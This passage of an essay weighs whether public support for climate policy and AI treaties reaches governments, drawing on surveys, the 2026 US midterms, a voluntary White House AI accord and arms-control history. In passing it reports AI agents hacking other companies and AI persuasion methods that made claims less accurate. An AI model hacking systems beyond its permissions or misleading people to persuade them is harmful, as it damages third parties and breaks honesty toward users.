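Even a perfectly balanced assembly would differ from the public once its members began to learn. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* calls their conclusions a hypothetical public will, meaning what people would want if they knew more. That can be a good reason for a government to listen to these conclusions, but they don't predict the result of a referendum, because most voters will have read no briefing and some will have heard only from opponents.

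Informing a few people does little to close this gap. If deliberation raised support for a treaty from 45% to 60% among participants, and one voter in ten took part, national support would rise by 1.5 points. AI conversations could reach many more people at a low cost, but they would not necessarily leave voters well informed. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, and participants in the 2026 experiments were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

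## Whether public support reaches governments

Some researchers doubt that campaigners need to persuade many more voters. They argue that majorities already favour international cooperation, even in countries that would pay for it, yet governments do not act. If they are right, something is stopping public support from influencing governments. But some people in those majorities might say they support cooperation only to look generous, and others might support it without letting it affect their vote.

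### Support in the countries that would pay

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. It reports a 2023 survey that asked 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States about a "Global Climate Scheme". The scheme would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell emission permits to polluting companies and use the money to pay every adult on Earth the same basic income. The poorest people would gain, and a typical person in any of the five countries would lose money.

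Respondents read what the scheme would cost someone in their country. They then answered questions about who would gain and lose, with prizes for correct answers, and saw the right answers before giving their view. Support was 76% in the four European countries and 54% in the United States, where 74% of Joe Biden's voters and 26% of Donald Trump's backed the scheme. The researchers had deliberately picked large, rich countries where an earlier survey had found relatively low support for such policies.

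That earlier survey, of 40,680 people in 20 countries, suggests that costs still matter. In rich countries, support for a global carbon tax was 28 percentage points lower than for a global limit on emissions. Only the tax question stated the policy's costs, although people may also simply prefer limits to taxes. Some of the majorities also look larger because the reported percentages usually exclude indifferent respondents. In rich countries, 84% of those with an opinion supported the limit on emissions, but only 64% of all respondents did.

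A newer survey shows a similar drop in support when the money is the respondent's own. According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), 73.5% of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wanted rich countries to give 0.5% of their national income to the governments of poor ones, while 59.5% would donate 0.5% of their own income.

### Testing for insincere answers

Fabre and colleagues used a list experiment to check whether people had exaggerated their support. In a list experiment, one randomly chosen group sees a short list of policies, and another sees the same list with one policy added. People say only how many of the policies they support. An answer of "two" doesn't show whether someone supports the added policy, so they have no reason to lie about it.

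People whose list left out the Climate Scheme supported 1.317 policies on average, and adding the scheme raised the average by 0.624. Because the lists were assigned at random and each supporter of the scheme adds one policy to the count, this increase implies that 62.4% of people support it. When asked directly, 65% said yes.

The gap of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with people exaggerating their support by as much as eight points. An exaggeration that large would make little difference in Europe but could matter in the United States, where the list experiment estimated support at 52%, with a margin of error of roughly eight points. That estimate is too imprecise to confirm that a majority of Americans support the scheme.

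A list experiment detects only people who hide their real view, not those who sincerely like an idea they first heard of five minutes ago. The researchers therefore asked whether people would sign a petition for the scheme, and told them that the result would go to the office of their president or prime minister. Support hardly changed among Americans and fell by seven points, to 69%, among Europeans. But nobody had to sign anything, and in the vaccine experiment only about one in six of those who promised to sign a petition followed the link to send it.

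People might also support generous policies to feel good about themselves, as long as the policies seem unlikely to happen. Economists call this feeling a "warm glow". *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025), a later study by the same lead author, tested for it in a survey of 12,001 people in eleven rich countries. A random half of respondents read about steps that governments had already agreed, such as a charge on shipping that would partly fund poor countries. This raised the share who thought large international transfers were likely from 33% to about 40%. If support had come from a warm glow, it should have fallen, but the share of global policies that people supported rose by one point. The test is weak because it changed few people's expectations. The news that governments had agreed on something could also have raised support by acting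 as a cue.

### Choosing between political programmes

Someone who sincerely supports the Climate Scheme may still care much more about hospitals than about the climate. To test whether the scheme could affect votes, Fabre and colleagues asked people to choose between two political programmes with randomly drawn policies. One always included the scheme, and the other had no foreign policy. 60% of Europeans and 58% of Americans chose the programme with the scheme, compared with the 50% expected if the scheme made no difference.

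These choices were all within the left. Europeans imagined that a left or centre-left coalition was about to win and chose its programme, while the Americans, none of whom were Republicans, chose between two candidates in a Democratic primary. The scheme also did not have to compete with any foreign policy. In a related test with more varied programmes, including the scheme raised a programme's chances of being chosen by 9 to 13 points in Britain, France and Germany, but by no more than 4 points in Spain and the United States, where the effect was not significant.

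In another test, which was more like a general election, people chose between a progressive programme and a conservative one. For half of them, the progressive programme also included the scheme. Adding it raised the progressive share by 11 points in France and made no significant difference in the other four countries. A politician who endorsed the scheme would therefore probably not lose votes, but in most countries would not gain many either.

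None of these choices came after a campaign against the scheme. Support was 11 points lower among Americans who first read six arguments against it and three in favour than among those who read none. Fabre points out that support for the Green New Deal, an American climate plan, fell by a similar amount once politicians began to argue about it. A loss of 11 points would leave a comfortable majority in Europe but probably not in the United States. The arguments also reduced support for an unrelated tax on rich Americans by seven points, so some respondents may have confused the two policies or become more negative in general.

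### Everyone thinks others are less willing

Politicians may fail to act because they do not know that the majority exists. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but believe that most others do not. Fabre offered prizes for accurate guesses about support for the Climate Scheme. The median respondent underestimated support in their own country by 16 points, and people outside the United States underestimated American support by 22 points.

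The largest study of this kind concerns climate change. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries and found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming, as Fabre and colleagues note. On average, people thought that only 43% of their compatriots would. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026), a reanalysis of American data, found that people underestimated support for climate policies by 17 to 42 points, depending on the policy and the group, and that even Democrats guessed too low. The gap was largest for building renewable energy on public land, which 80% of Americans supported.

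Such errors could damage cooperation. A conditional cooperator who wrongly believes that others will not contribute has a reason to hold back, and so does a government that underestimates support in a partner country.

Correcting people's misperceptions of public support sometimes increases their own support. In an American experiment, Andre and colleagues told people how many other Americans were trying to fight global warming or thought that people should. This increased donations to a climate charity and support for climate policies, especially among people who doubted that global warming was a serious threat. Fabre and colleagues told some Americans the true level of support for their scheme, but support in that group remained at about half, perhaps because the true figure was only a bare majority. Nobody seems to have tested the same correction with an AI treaty.

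Politicians make the same mistake. Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley (2019) found that political elites in the United States and China, like ordinary citizens, underestimated how many people held pro-climate views. Experiments on whether better information changes what legislators do have had mixed results:

- Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wished.
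- Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2020) invited 2,346 American legislators to view their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% looked, and those who did were no better at estimating the opinions afterwards.

Both experiments concerned domestic policy. Fabre also doubts that ignorance of public support fully explains why politicians rarely debate global policies, because people also underestimate support for national climate policies, which politicians debate regularly.

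### How a policy can have 70% support and decide no votes

Low salience is a simpler explanation. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters support an AI treaty and 30 oppose it, but only two supporters and five opponents care enough to switch parties over it. A candidate who endorses the treaty gains two votes and loses five, even though most voters agree with her.

Fabre's survey suggests that global redistribution has this problem. Before respondents knew what the survey was about, they wrote down their concerns and named important issues that politicians neglect. They mostly wrote about the cost of living and almost never mentioned global inequality. When they divided the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave public services in poor countries 17.5% on average, slightly less than an equal share.

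The American elections of November 2026 tested whether AI had become an issue that decides votes. The answer depends heavily on what pollsters asked. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in an October survey described in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* covers an AP-NORC poll about priorities for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which voters named the country's single most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes an exit poll, which interviews people who have just voted.

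| Question | AI | Leading concern |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC News) | 3% (AI data centres) | Cost of living |
| Very important to your vote (Pew) | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| High priority for the next Congress (AP-NORC) | About 40% (new laws on AI) | Cost of living, about 80% |
| Major factor in your vote (CBS News exit poll) | Over 50% (AI data centres) | Cost of living and corruption, about 90% each |

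The "major factor" question makes AI look most important, but voters could give that answer about any number of issues, and about nine in ten gave it about government corruption (CBS News, 2026). Questions that allow only one choice are a better guide to what decides votes, though they don't show how much people care about other issues. They can also leave AI out. The NBC News exit poll figures that the Romanian outlet Gândul published in *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite* cover six issues, from the economy to the climate, and add up to 100% without AI.

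Voters usually opposed data centres when they could vote on them directly. Reason counts 41 local measures, most of them bans, pauses or stricter planning rules, and opponents of data centres won all but two. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so they do not amount to a national vote. Opinion on data centres had less visible effects in elections for office. Most Republicans told CBS News they did not want a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Democrats who stressed the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard to stand out.

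A data centre may raise a family's electricity bill and spoil its view, and a town can vote to keep it out. An AI treaty doesn't affect households in these ways, and Americans can't vote on one directly. None of these pollsters asked how much international AI rules mattered to people's votes.

### A voluntary accord with AI companies

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the elections, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. They agreed on four safeguards for the most advanced models:

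- controls to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
- a team inside each company to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it created no legal duties and has no penalties or means of enforcement, and the signatories did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards the auditors would apply.

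The next day, the Quinnipiac University Poll published the survey in which 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. In addition, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, to whom the government had largely left safety.

However, public opinion may partly explain why there was an accord at all. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump had said that same day that his government would not limit AI's development, so a voluntary accord let him respond to those fears without changing his position. There was also pressure from several executives, who had called for a slowdown after AI agents hacked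 other companies.

According to an earlier version of the Associated Press article, Trump also said that the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or reduce energy costs near data centres, which he presented as a way to make data centres popular. These promises were voluntary, like the accord, but they addressed specific complaints that voters were about to act on. More people supported safety standards than opposed data centres, but their support was less of a threat to politicians.

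The signatories said it might make sense to turn their commitments into law later. If Congress does so, the accord will look like a first step toward regulation rather than a substitute for it. Quinnipiac did not ask whether the accord satisfied the people who wanted mandatory standards, and other pollsters have yet to show whether it did.

### Does opinion lead or follow?

A deeper objection to the claim that governments ignore the public is that the public may get its views on foreign policy from politicians. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz examined repeated surveys of the same voters and found that they more often adopted the positions of politicians they already supported than switched to politicians who shared their views. If this is true of AI treaties, a president can learn little from majority support today, because he could reduce that support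 by arguing against the treaties.

Most Americans still wanted mandatory AI standards after months of opposition from the president, which does not fit this account well. But Republicans' views on the pace of AI may have moved towards his over the same months. A treaty would also be easier for him to discredit than safety standards, because it would be less familiar.

Other political scientists reply that public opinion limits what leaders can do even if it does not determine what they do. V. O. Key (1961) compared it to a system of dikes that channels government action. An experiment by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) supports this view. They asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a military crisis and randomly varied what the members read about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when they had read that the public favoured it,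 and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. This may not hold for rules for inspecting data centres, which may never get the front-page coverage that a military crisis does.

### What opinion did to arms control

Two US Senate votes on nuclear testing show that public support for a treaty can be a poor predictor of whether the Senate will approve it. In 1963 about four in five Americans supported a treaty to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In 1999 a similar share supported a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so a minority can defeat a popular one.

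The politics of the two nuclear test ban treaties differed more than the polls did. President Kennedy campaigned for the 1963 treaty, the Republican leader in the Senate came to support it, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk. In 1999 the Senate's Republican leaders opposed the second treaty, and the United States had stopped testing seven years earlier. Support for the 1963 treaty also grew during Kennedy's campaign, so the public was following his lead as well as making it easier for him to win the Senate's approval.

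The nuclear freeze movement did not achieve its main demand. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution, but neither superpower froze its arsenal. In the 1984 presidential election, Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported one. A clear majority of Americans wanted a mutual freeze, so many of its supporters must have voted for Reagan because they cared more about something else, such as the recovering economy.

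The movement may still have affected policy. Reagan's government opened talks on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982, the same month as the large New York demonstration. Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped persuade the administration to negotiate. Congress also limited the new MX missile to 50, half the number Reagan wanted. But the treaties that reduced arsenals came only after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader, and Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons. The movement probably made talks harder to avoid, but their success depended more on the two leaders.

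### When the public wants to compete

Newer technologies may give public opinion more influence over security policy. Singer's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), argues that people now encounter such technologies in daily life. They buy drones in shops and worry that their government will ban an app they use, such as TikTok, on security grounds. The public therefore now debates decisions that officials once made in private.

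Singer also cites the American effort to land on the moon as a decision that public opinion shaped, but that example is debatable. The historian Roger Launius reviewed polls from the 1960s and found that a majority thought the moon programme was worth its cost only around the time of the 1969 landing. A government can evidently pursue an expensive technology for years without firm public support.

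Singer's own research is more useful on what the public would ask for. He used survey experiments and natural experiments, which compare people before and after real events. In Britain, people preferred to buy technology from friendly countries. In Taiwan, whose computer chip industry may help deter a Chinese attack, people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. In Israel, people responded to rocket attacks by favouring tougher policies, even though the Iron Dome defence system protected them from most physical harm.

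The Israeli result suggests that better defences against AI might not make the public calmer or readier to compromise, since people who were much safer than before still wanted a forceful response. If AI became an issue that decided elections, voters who saw it mainly as a contest with China might push their government to move faster. A politician who followed them would be as responsive to public opinion as one who signed a treaty that voters wanted.
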